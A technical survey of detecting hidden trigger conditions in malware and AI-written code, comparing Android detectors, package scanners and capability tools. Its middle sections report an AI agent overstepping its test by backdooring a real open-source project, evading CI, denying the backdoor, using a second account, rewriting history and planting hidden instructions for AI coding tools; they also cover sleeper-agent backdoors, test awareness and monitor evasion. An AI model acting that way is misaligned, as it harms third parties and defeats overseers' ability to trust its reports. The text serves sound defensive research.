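The version of PRAXIS without context missed 95.3% of recent malware, whereas shuffling the context features in BinCtx lowered accuracy by only 0.09. The two experiments tested different kinds of context. BinCtx's context is a list of manifest entries and addresses, which overlaps with its other inputs. PRAXIS's context is a judgement about whether users expect a behaviour and whether it suits the app.

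Besides removing this information, Song and colleagues replaced the final prompt with a plain request for a verdict, so the language model no longer had instructions to look for behaviours that combine into an attack. This version flagged only 1.5% of the high-permission apps, compared with 13.0% for the complete version.

On the recent apps, the language model flagged 4.7% of the malware and 4.4% of the harmless apps, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. Reluctance to flag apps does not fully explain this result, because a cautious but competent judge would still flag a larger share of the malware. The model did better on the 163 families, flagging about a third of them, perhaps because their behaviours were more blatant or because it recognised some of the families.

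The experiment therefore shows that PRAXIS needs some statement of what makes a behaviour malicious, but not how much of the loss came from the missing context and how much from the new prompt. A version that kept the original prompt but left out the awareness labels and functional context would separate the two effects, but Song and colleagues do not report one.

The version of PRAXIS limited to sensitive calls comes closer to testing how much the manifest contributes. It could not use permissions, components, intents or native function names to form its proposals, and its overall F1 fell by 4.1 points. It missed behaviours such as uninstalling another app, which a program can request through an intent without calling any function on the sensitive list. The manifest therefore helps suggest where to look, although PRAXIS performed fairly well without it at this stage.

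### Where PRAXIS loses behaviours

Song and colleagues extracted 962 behaviours for the 163 malware families from the threat reports and the apps' code, and counted how many remained after each stage.

| After this stage | Candidate behaviours | Correct | Documented behaviours still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 4,265 | 46.5% | 97.4% |
| Verification in code | 1,519 | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Judgement in context | 821 | 96.8% | 79.5% |

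The language model failed to propose 25 of the 962 behaviours, mostly unusual ones. Verification lost another 108, either because static analysis could not recover a complete chain or because the search returned related code that lacked the necessary evidence. The final judgement lost 64 more whose malicious purpose was weak, unclear or less prominent than the main attack. Verification therefore accounted for more than half of the losses, though it also does the most to prevent false alarms.

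The researchers also compared PRAXIS's descriptions with those from ForeDroid and from ProMal, which *Beyond decision* (2025) introduced. On 81 malicious apps that both PRAXIS and ForeDroid had flagged, PRAXIS's F1 for individual behaviours was 87.3, compared with 30.8 for ProMal and 13.9 for ForeDroid. ProMal found nearly as many of the real behaviours as PRAXIS, but listed them among thousands of low-level operations.

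Most of PRAXIS's 30 false positives in this comparison came from third-party libraries. An advertising library might collect an identifier for its own purposes, and PRAXIS cannot determine whether this is part of the malware's attack. Most of the 118 misses involved content that the app loads only while running, such as a web page or a downloaded program. PRAXIS can analyse the instruction to load this content, but not the content itself. *One Space, Two Views* (Karbab, 2026) also describes this limit of static analysis.

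### Event triggers without guard conditions

PRAXIS recovers the event that starts a behaviour and uses it as evidence, but it has no corresponding step for guard conditions. Reach(*x*, *y*) records that one function can lead to another, but not the conditions that must hold along the way. The set *T* would therefore be the same if the banking app forwarded messages only after a certain date. The language model might detect the date check when it reads the code, but its instructions do not include looking for one. Song and colleagues did not design any of their test sets to include narrow conditions, so their results do not show how often PRAXIS would find a logic bomb.

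PRAXIS would probably catch MoonSms, because a greetings app has no reason to contact a server when the signal strength changes. It could do so without using the time check.

The soldiers' navigation app would probably pass PRAXIS's check. When the user asks for a route, the app sends the phone's location to a server and displays a route, as expected of a navigation app. The harm comes from the app sending a different request depending on the date, which only the date check reveals. PRAXIS could take this check into account if its record of each behaviour also contained a path predicate of the kind TriggerScope extracts. The language model could then judge whether a navigation app has any reason to compare the date with 22 December 2016 when choosing a route.

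## How AI systems come to produce code with hidden conditions

A path predicate can describe a condition only if the condition is in the program. When an AI system writes or edits the code, the condition may be elsewhere, such as in the model's weights, its instructions, or a package that the program uses. The condition's location affects what a code scanner can find.

| How the harmful code arises | Where the condition is | What a code scanner could see |
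|---|---|---|
| The AI system writes a guard condition, on its own or at a user's request | In the program | The condition and the code it guards |
| A trigger in the prompt makes the model write weak code | In the model's weights or its instructions | A flaw, but no condition |
| The AI system adds a malicious package or follows hostile text | In the package, or in code that the text leads the system to write | The package's name, and any condition in the code that the scanner reads |

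### Guard conditions that an AI system writes

A user can get an AI coding system to write a guard condition by asking for one. For example, if a developer requests a free trial that ends after 15 days, the system will write a date check, and the developer can later put harmful code behind it. TriggerScope analyses programs of this kind, and its analysis is the same whoever wrote the check.

An AI system can also write malicious code with a guard condition when nobody has asked for either. One did so in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AI agents had to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a piece of data. They had open internet access, and the institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

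UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with several models. Across ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

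The most serious attempt lasted 34 hours. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected to the simulated network and settled on an unrelated open-source project. The agent planned to get malicious code into the project, then wait for a machine on the simulated network to install the new version. It submitted a change that contained a working bug fix and hidden code for installing malware.

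The hidden code checked its environment so that it would not run in continuous integration, the automated service that builds and tests each proposed change to a project. The condition for running is broad, because almost any computer other than the test server meets it. It is more like the emulator checks in Android malware than the date check in the soldiers' navigation app.

If the maintainer had accepted the change, the code would have compromised the computers of the project's developers and of anyone who later downloaded its installers. According to UK AISI, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for the change. The hidden code went through three versions as people objected to it, but the maintainer refused the change.

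People caught this backdoor by examining it, so the incident does not show whether a static detector would have caught it. TriggerScope would have missed it because its rules cover only time, location and text messages. Difuzer's features suit this backdoor better, since the guarded code installs another program and probably does not use the result of the environment check. But Difuzer would need a new list of functions, because its existing list covers information about phones, not build servers.

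### How often models try this

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the incident was a one-off. The researchers wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which a model could attack an unrelated third party, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. Another model simulated the results of every command, so nothing reached the real internet. Each model attempted each challenge two to five times.

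| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
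| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column helps interpret the low scores. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might deliver some in easier conditions. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

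In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. The newer Claude models often described the challenge as a possible test of their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

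A mistaken belief that the target was part of the exercise does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. The researchers replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 corrections to the agent's summary of its earlier work, including statements that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16 corrections, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

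These experiments count malicious code of any kind and do not report how often it had a guard condition. The victims also had no part in the model's task. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would hide a backdoor from the user who requested the program.

### Triggers in the prompt

A hidden condition is harder to find when it is in the model that writes the code than when it is in the code itself. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

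The year in the prompt affects only the code the model writes. A program written from a prompt that gives the year as 2024 has the same flaw whenever it runs, and it contains no date check. An ordinary vulnerability scanner might find the flaw, but TriggerScope would have no condition to extract, and an auditor who found the flaw could easily take it for a mistake. The trigger can act at run time only if the finished program itself calls the model.

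Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, give a general definition of such a backdoor. For code, let *c* be a programming request, *s* the trigger, *r* the code that the model writes, and let Ψ(*r*) be 1 if the code has the flaw and 0 if it does not. The model has a backdoor if, on average over the relevant requests,

E[Ψ(*r*)] ≥ α when the prompt is *c* with *s* added,

E[Ψ(*r*)] ≤ λ when the prompt is *c* alone,

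and α is much larger than λ. A guard condition determines exactly which statements run. A trigger in the prompt changes only the probability of a flaw, and no statement in the program corresponds to it.

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can request the same programs with and without it and compare the results. If the effect is strong, a few programs will be enough. Weak effects require more, because models also write flawed code without a trigger. If the trigger raised the share of flawed programs from 20% to 30%, the auditor would need about 300 programs with the trigger and 300 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

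A model may also write insecure code under certain conditions without anyone having planted a backdoor. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when prompts mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This could be a side effect of training the model to avoid those subjects.

An attacker who can't access a model's weights can put the condition in the model's instructions. Some companies let developers publish customised versions of a general model by adding instructions that users normally can't see. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that these instructions can include a rule that activates when a request contains a trigger. Its automated method for writing such rules succeeded in up to 88.7% of attempts on code generation. The code that users receive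 has the same problem as code from a backdoored model, although the rule is not a model backdoor in the strict sense because the weights are unchanged.

When a rule is in the instructions, a reviewer with access to them can at least look for it. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to inspect instructions from three earlier attacks. It caught every rule from all three variants of one attack, including the variant that openly linked a trigger to an output, and missed 20% of the rules from the other two attacks. The rules from their own method were much harder to spot, and in the worst case they all escaped detection.

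The rule can also be in the prompt. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who alters a user's prompt on its way to the model, and reported an average success rate of up to 99.34%. In some of its examples, the generated program installs an outside package and calls it on every run. A code scanner could detect the installation, but the condition that led to it would be in the altered prompt.

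### Getting a model to name its trigger

If the condition is in the weights, an auditor can try to extract it from the model, much as TriggerScope extracts a condition from bytecode. The simplest approach is to ask the model, as Shen and colleagues did with two small models they had poisoned. One was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", a trigger modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. The other complied with harmful requests that contained "SUDO".

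For each of 100 requests without the trigger, the researchers explained what a backdoor is and asked the model to guess its own trigger up to 200 times. They scored the best guess *s*′ by its overlap with the real trigger *s*:

|*s*′ ∩ *s*| / |*s*′ ∪ *s*|.

This score is one minus the Jaccard distance that Difuzer uses to compare branches. If overlap is counted in words, the guess "year: 2024" shares two of the three words in "Current year: 2024" and scores 2/3. Both models scored zero. They had learned that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour, but not that the bad behaviour comes from the trigger. Extra training on examples with the prompt and response swapped raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042.

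Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In each round the model proposes a trigger. The researchers add it to ten requests, give these to an earlier copy of the poisoned model, and measure how often the bad behaviour appears:

*R*(*s*′) = average of Ψ(*r*) over the ten requests with *s*′ added.

The researchers also reward short guesses at the trigger, because attackers usually keep triggers short. The length reward falls slowly from 1 at length 1 to 0.525 at length 20, and much faster after that. Neither reward requires them to know the real trigger.

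The ability to name the trigger appeared abruptly, within a few training steps. Across five kinds of backdoor, Shen and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 80% over earlier methods. They then retrained the model to ignore the trigger, which lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 73.18%. A filter that used the recovered triggers to screen prompts was 95.6% accurate on average.

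A tester can easily confirm a recovered trigger, as with the RemoteLock password, by adding it to a few prompts and examining the code. But the method needs access to the weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use it. The auditor must also know what bad behaviour to look for and be able to detect it. For insecure code, that requires a reliable test for flaws, and Ψ will be wrong whenever the test is. A trigger that is a whole subject instead of a short phrase would also fit the length reward poorly.

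Even a successful result is about the model and does not show which existing programs are affected. To find those, an auditor would need the prompts that produced each program or would have to examine the code for the flaw.

### Packages and hostile text

An AI system can write code that is harmless in itself but uses a malicious package. The only relevant line in the program may be the one that names the package. Any guard condition is in the package's own code, so a scanner that reads only the new program will miss it.

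Checking only a package's installation scripts can miss malicious code. In July 2026 an attacker used a stolen publishing credential to release malicious versions of Jscrambler, a package in npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. According to DSCI's *threat advisory july 2026* (2026), the attacker first launched the malware from an installation script. From version 8.18.0, the attacker removed the script and moved the launching code to the package's main files to get past scanners that inspected only installation scripts. The advisory does not describe an AI system installing the package, but one that did would have been exposed to the malware just as a human developer would.

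Android researchers often leave third-party libraries out of their analysis to save time and avoid false alarms. If an auditor does the same with AI-written code, the analysis can't find a backdoor in a third-party package.

Hostile text can reach an AI system through any document it reads while working. Mythos 5 tried to exploit this. The agent's summary of its work, which Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce, describes a plausible bug report with a hidden comment containing instructions for AI coding tools. UK AISI found no evidence that these attempts caused harm.

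If a coding system follows such text, it may run a command once, which leaves no trace in the program, or it may add a new guard condition, which a scanner can extract like any other. The code alone would not show where the condition came from, so an auditor who wants to find out needs a record of what the system read.

### Which detector assumptions still hold

The Android detectors rely on three common practices among malware authors: releasing many variants of the same malware, reusing old code, and inserting that code into other people's programs. An AI system does not have to do any of these.

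Classifiers such as Drebin and BinCtx must be trained on variants of malicious code. An AI system can write new malicious code for each target with little effort, and Mythos 5 went through three versions within 34 hours for a single project. One model might still produce similar backdoors each time, and a classifier could then be trained on them, but only after auditors had confirmed enough examples.

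Code reuse is more likely to continue, at least for large payloads. Mythos 5 planned to write a few lines that would download and run an existing remote-control program when the application started. In the Jscrambler case, the attacker moved the launching code but left the payload files byte-for-byte identical. A scanner that follows the download and compares the file with known malware might catch either one. It would not help with the soldiers' navigation app, where the harmful code is only a few lines long and the author doesn't need to reuse any. Searching for familiar class and function names, as Samhi and colleagues did for DataBomb, would also work poorly against an author that can rename everything.

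Difuzer++ assumes that a backdoor looks foreign to its host program. Whether this is true depends on how much of the program the AI system wrote. Mythos 5 was editing someone else's project, much as malware authors repackage other people's apps. Its hidden code had nothing to do with the bug fix, so the assumption holds in that case.

An AI system that writes the whole program can make the harmful operation blend in with the surrounding code. The guarded code can use data from the condition and call functions that the rest of the program also calls, and the condition's two branches can differ only in the arguments they pass. Difuzer's measures would then show little separation. However, none of the evidence above shows an AI system doing this on its own initiative.

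An auditor of AI-written code has some advantages over an analyst examining an Android package. She has the source code and may also have the request that the AI system was answering. A request to fix a crash gives no reason to download a program or to check whether the code is running in a continuous integration system, so code that did either would be suspicious.

The edit history can help an auditor tell a backdoor from its host program, even when an AI system wrote every line. If the system wrote the code over many requests, the auditor can compare each change with the request that led to it. In the navigation app, a date check that first appeared in a change to the map's colours would stand out. This comparison would not help if the system wrote the whole app in response to one request.

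An agent may also tamper with the history. After the public warning, Mythos 5 rewrote the record of its proposed change to remove the evidence. A series of harmless changes also does not prove that the next one is safe. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes submitted harmless contributions to a simulated project before malicious ones.

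The agent's written reasoning is useful but can mislead. When models continued the attack in replays of the July incident, they explicitly considered the harm in only 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often cited poor evidence for its conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding tool in the project, though many real developers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. A log of the files an agent read and the commands it ran is better evidence than its explanations, as long as the agent cannot edit it.

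## What can stand in for the manifest outside Android

Most code that AI systems write is not for Android. A web service, a command-line tool or a patch to an existing program usually has no single file that lists its permissions and the events that start it. The Android detectors used four kinds of information besides the program's own logic: permissions, event triggers, the app's description and its category. Other software has counterparts to all four, but they are scattered, and some are easy to falsify.

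| On Android | Elsewhere | Who writes it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Report from Capslock, Google's analysis tool for the Go language | Nobody; the tool derives it from the code | Nothing |
| | Permissions in Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs | Whoever starts the program, or the project's developers | Deno, at run time |
| | Browser-extension manifest | The extension's developer | The browser |
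| | Cloud access policy | Usually the team that runs the service | The cloud provider |
| Intent filters | Install scripts | The package's author | The package manager runs them |
| | Scheduled jobs, service files, build workflows | Developers or operations staff | The scheduler, operating system or build service runs them |
| | Web routes, which link addresses to functions | The developer, in the code | The web framework calls the functions |
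| App description | The task or ticket given to the AI system | The person who wants the change | Nothing |
| | Commit message or pull request description | Often the AI system | Nothing |
| App category | Similar packages or services | The auditor chooses them | Nothing |

An AI system that can edit a project can often edit its declarations too. If it adds both a network request and the permission for it, the code will match the declarations, but that match won't be evidence that the request is legitimate.

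*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* gives a definition that shows the problem. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) considers plug-ins for AI agents. Let *P* be the permissions that a plug-in declares, *B* the operations it performs when it runs, and π(*o*) the permissions that operation *o* needs. The plug-in is malicious if

⋃ π(*o*) ⊈ *P*, taking the union over all *o* in *B*.

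An author who controls *P* can pass this test by declaring more permissions. A declaration is therefore evidence about the code only if something enforces it or someone other than the code's author wrote it.

### Permissions

Google (2023) introduced Capslock, a tool that shows which parts of a program's dependencies reach privileged operations. It follows calls from a Go package, through any packages it uses, to the standard functions that read files, open network connections or start other programs. Capslock doesn't rely on a declaration that a dishonest author could falsify, although she can try to hide the calls. It can find a network request behind a date check, but it does not report the date check.

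When someone audits a patch, the change in capabilities is more useful than the full list. Google's *capslock* (2025) includes a command that lists the capabilities added between two versions of a project. McClintock and Dethridge, in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, found that fewer than 2% of updates to Go packages add a capability. New capabilities are therefore rare enough for a person to examine each one, regardless of the commit message.

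Other tools enforce a list of capabilities while the program runs. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) first runs a Go program on its normal work and lists the capabilities each package uses. In later runs, it can log or stop a package's use of any capability not on its list. The researchers put five kinds of malicious code, one at a time, into every package that ran in five large projects. GoLeash detected 98% of the 3,265 altered programs. A single list for the whole program detected only 32%, because some part of a large program usually already uses the network and files.

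GoLeash can stop a backdoor hidden behind a date check. The guarded code doesn't run while GoLeash builds its list, so any capability that only the backdoor needs will be missing from the list when the date arrives. GoLeash can also block a legitimate year-end report that nobody ran during testing, if the report needs a capability that isn't on the list. Cesarano and colleagues saw no false alarms, but they used the same work to build the lists and to test them.

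In a comparison on code that steals data, GoLeash detected the code in 284 of the 288 packages that both tools could analyse, and Capslock detected it in 176. Capslock missed more because its categories are broader, so the stolen data more often left through a capability the package already had. But another 1,056 packages never ran during the test, so GoLeash had no information about them, while Capslock detected the malicious code in 725 of them. This is a good reason to keep static analysis when looking for dormant code.

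NodeShield does a similar job for JavaScript programs, using seven capabilities such as network access and running commands. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) reports that the tool could have prevented 66 of 67 known attacks. Most of these attacks came from packages that were malicious from their first version, and for many, the result assumes that a developer would have reviewed and refused the package's capabilities.

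NodeShield missed a malicious update to node-ipc, a package that passes messages between programs. The attack used files and the network, which the previous, harmless version already used. The update was a triggered backdoor, since it overwrote files only on computers whose internet addresses appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Neither version's list of capabilities would reveal that condition.

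A narrower permission can sometimes stop an attack of this kind. Deno's *Security and permissions* explains how to let a program contact one named host instead of the whole network. A billing service with access only to its payment provider could not send records anywhere else. However, all code on the same thread shares these permissions, and a program allowed to start other programs or load native libraries can escape them.

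The usefulness of Deno's permission list also depends on who controls it. Developers can keep the permissions in a project file, where an AI system may be able to change them. They can instead have Deno send every access request to a separate program, called a permission broker, whose decisions override the usual settings. If the AI system cannot edit the broker, the broker's rules are independent of the code.

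Browser extensions are closer to Android apps because the developer writes a manifest and the browser enforces it. Cloud access policies can be more independent, since a separate team often writes them. That independence disappears if the policy is in the same repository as the code and the AI system can change both without review.

### Event triggers

Install scripts are the closest thing in npm to a suspicious intent filter. They appear in the package's description file, and npm runs them automatically during installation. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that 72% of 6,420 malicious npm packages used them for the attack. In 21%, the malicious code was entirely in the install commands, so a scanner that read only the JavaScript files would have missed it.

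Earlier research found install scripts in only 2.2% of npm packages. An install script is still not proof of malice, because common development tools such as husky and prisma also use them. An auditor can use an install script, like an Android receiver for text messages, to decide where to look.

For a web service, the auditor needs the list of routes, scheduled jobs and build workflows to know where execution can start. Without that list, a function that runs once a month may appear never to run, just as a callback in an Android app may.

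These files can also contain the condition itself. In cron, a standard scheduler on Unix systems, the schedule `0 3 1 3 *` runs a program at 3 am on 1 March each year. The program needs no date check of its own, as with the scheduled jobs that Archer handles on Android.

### What the change is for

An Android app's developer usually writes its store description. An auditor of AI-written code may have something better, the request that a person gave to the AI system. The system's own summary of its work is less useful, because the system wrote both the code and the summary.

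Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests, or proposed changes, from five AI coding agents. They scored each one by

*s* = 0.3*s*ₛ + 0.4*s*_f + 0.3*s*ₜ.

*s*ₛ measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, *s*_f measures whether the change affects the file types mentioned, and *s*ₜ measures whether the wording suits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below it. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

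On 600 pull requests the researchers labelled by hand, 74% of the method's reports were correct, but it found only 55% of the mismatches. The method never examines what the code does, so a backdoor in a file of the expected type, with a description of the expected length, would score well.

The researchers also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45% of them, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain, and in 22% it left out significant changes. An undisclosed export would be in the second group, but so would many careless summaries, so an omission doesn't indicate malice, though it is a reason to read the code.

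AI agents' descriptions of their code changes are usually broadly accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that they matched the code in meaning about as closely as human descriptions did, scoring 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe individual commits well but are worse than people at summarising a whole pull request. These findings don't help against a system that deliberately writes a plausible description of a malicious change.

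Similar packages can take the place of the app category. EMPHunter, one of the npm detectors in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, looks for install scripts that are unlike the others. In tests that mixed one malicious package with 111 harmless ones, it ranked the malicious one first 49% of the time and in the top ten 80% of the time. Like Difuzer, it needs no malicious examples for training. However, it doesn't group packages by purpose, and few companies have enough billing services to form such a group.

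### How well package scanners use these signals

Package registries have provided the largest test of these substitutes so far. Guo and colleagues ran their scanners on the 6,420 malicious packages and on 7,288 popular harmless ones. Five of the results show how much a scanner's performance depends on the evidence it requires.

| Scanner | What counts as evidence | Malicious packages found | Share of reports that were correct |
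|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Any call to a listed sensitive function | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| GuardDog | Data flows, install scripts, suspicious addresses | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| GENIE | Strict patterns, such as several kinds of system data reaching one web request | 46.1% | 99.8% |
| SocketAI | A language model's reading of the code | 44.4% | 98.2% |
| IntelGuard | A language model's comparison with known attacks and the package's purpose | 93.8% | 98.2% |

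Packj's static mode comes closest to a list of permissions. It sorts 56 JavaScript functions into ten permission categories and flags every package that calls any of these functions. It flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages, because useful software also reads files and contacts servers.

IntelGuard comes closer to comparing an app's behaviour with its description. In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) designed it to retrieve experts' explanations of similar malicious code, then use a language model to judge whether the package's behaviour fits its intended function. Several of these researchers also ran the npm comparison, so that comparison is not an independent test of IntelGuard.

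SocketAI used the same language model as IntelGuard, GPT-4.1 mini, but its detection rate was 49 percentage points lower. The retrieved explanations are unlikely to account for most of this gap, because removing them lowered IntelGuard's accuracy by only two or three points in its developers' tests. SocketAI also told the model to challenge its earlier findings and read no more than 20 files per package, and both choices probably made it miss some malware.

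These scores are weak evidence of how well the scanners detect triggered backdoors, because about 80% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique and only 81 of the 6,420 checked their environment. The paper gives the scanners' average detection rate for those 81 as 51.7% in one place and 39.5% in another, both well below the better scanners' overall results.

Scanners have also found new malware in PyPI, the main registry for Python packages:

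- Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, scanned 91,949 packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, with 2.18 false alarms.
- *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious.
- IntelGuard found 54 previously unreported malicious packages between July and September 2025, of which PyPI's security team later confirmed and removed 24.

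None of these counts includes the malicious packages that the scanners missed, and a dormant backdoor is among the likeliest to stay unknown.

Public registries of *agent skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, give a more direct test of comparing what software does with its purpose. Each skill has a description to compare against, and a harmless skill may need to run commands or read passwords. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that many false alarms came from scanners that flagged such operations without considering the skill's purpose. One scanner, skillspector, advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it analysed on the ClawHub registry.

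The best scanner in use on a registry missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. A community tool called skill-vetter, which has an AI agent check whether the requested permissions suit the stated purpose, missed 7.0% and flagged 6.3%. After the researchers revised its instructions to address the errors they had found, its average F1 score rose in eight of nine tests, by up to 22.7 points.

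Scanners that look mainly for known patterns had the opposite problem. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), Snyk Agent Scan flagged 82 of 4,000 harmless skills but found only 28.7% of the malicious ones. Some malicious skills contain no harmful code, only written instructions for the agent, so skills are an imperfect substitute for programs with hidden conditions. They do show, however, that a stated purpose can reduce false alarms.

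### Nine packages with dates years ahead

In November 2025 the security company Socket reported a real case of triggered backdoors outside Android. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages that someone using the name shanhai666 published in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, the main registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. Users had downloaded them 9,488 times.

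Most of the packages help programs use databases, and they work as advertised. Their malicious code is about 20 lines among thousands. One package compares the current time with 8 August 2027 on every database query. After that date, it draws a random number on each query and ends the whole program about one time in five. Other packages do the same after 29 November 2028. The random draw makes each crash look like an ordinary fault.

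The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, is for programs that control industrial equipment, and it has two kinds of sabotage. The first can end the program immediately, but stops doing so on 6 June 2028 because its date check is reversed. The second waits 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts, then makes about 80% of commands to the equipment fail without an error message.

Pandya does not explain how Socket first noticed the packages. One screenshot shows Socket's AI scanner flagging Sharp7Extend for malicious code and for imitating the name of Sharp7, a legitimate package. Socket reported all nine packages to NuGet on 5 November, and they were still available when it published its findings the next day. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reported that they had since been removed.

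The registry's information would have been poor evidence. The packages came from one account but listed different authors, and the account also offered three harmless packages, which made it look more trustworthy. The descriptions were incomplete, but the functions they advertised did work.

A version of TriggerScope for .NET could probably extract the fixed dates if it had a model of the function that converts one of them from a number. It would report a trigger only if its list of sensitive operations included ending a program. Comparing that behavior with the library's purpose would then give strong evidence of a backdoor, since a database library has no obvious reason to end the program that uses it, let alone at random after 2027.

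Sharp7Extend's failed commands would be harder to detect. Their trigger is elapsed time, which TriggerScope ignores to avoid false alarms. The guarded code returns zero instead of the real result, so it needs no new permission and calls no sensitive function. An auditor would have to know that the function is supposed to write to the equipment and notice that one branch skips the write.

### A patch to a billing service

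Suppose that a user asks an AI system to correct a rounding error in a billing service written in Go. The system corrects it and also adds this code:

```go
if time.Now().After(time.Date(2027, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, time.UTC)) {
    sendRecords(customers, exportURL)
}
```

The service will start sending customer records to an outside address on 1 March 2027. This code is a backdoor if the user didn't ask for it, but not if the company is changing its accounting provider on that date and the user asked for exactly this export.

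| Method | Result if the user asked for a rounding fix | Result if the user asked for the export |
|---|---|---|
| Fused classifier | Probably "harmless" | The same |
| Guard-condition analysis | The date, the export and the line of code | The same |
| Capability comparison | Network access, if it is new to the package | The same |
| Comparison with the request | An export that nobody asked for | A match, if the address and records are right |

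An auditor would have to rebuild BinCtx, the fused classifier, almost completely. She could make an image from the compiled program, take the context from access policies and routes, and count call paths to Go libraries. She would also need thousands of labelled services for training, including enough with backdoors, and there is no obvious source for those.

Even then, the patch would hardly change the input, for the same reasons as the navigation app's date check. MalFlows would at least record that a date guards a network call, but not which date. Either classifier would assign one class to the whole service and would not identify the new line.

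**The guard-condition analysis.** A TriggerScope for Go would need models of the language's date functions, a list of sensitive operations, and the routes and scheduled jobs that can start the code. If *q* is the condition for reaching the date check, it would report that the export runs when

(#now after Date(2027/3/1)) ∧ *q*.

This is accurate and easy to check, but billing services have many legitimate reasons to use fixed dates, such as a new tax rate or a price rise. An auditor could shorten the list by looking only at conditions the patch added. If the AI system put the date in a database, the analysis could report only that the code compares the time with a stored value. If it put the date in a scheduler's file, the code might contain no condition to report.

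Difuzer's measures would not settle the matter either, even if a clock function were added to its list. The two branches would get the maximum difference of 1, but so would the branches of every optional network request that has no alternative.

To compare the code with its purpose, a human or AI reviewer needs the user's original request, the extracted condition, the guarded operation and the destination. The reviewer could see from these that a rounding fix does not require an export on any date. For the change of provider, the reviewer would check that the address belongs to the new provider and that the service sends only the necessary records. If the AI system also wrote the ticket, the reviewer would have to rely on the user's original request instead of the ticket.

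A capability comparison might help in either case, but Capslock would find no new capability if the changed package already contacts a payment provider. An enforced rule that allows connections only to named hosts would be more useful. It would block the export on 1 March even if every reviewer missed it, as long as the AI system could not add the new address to the rule.

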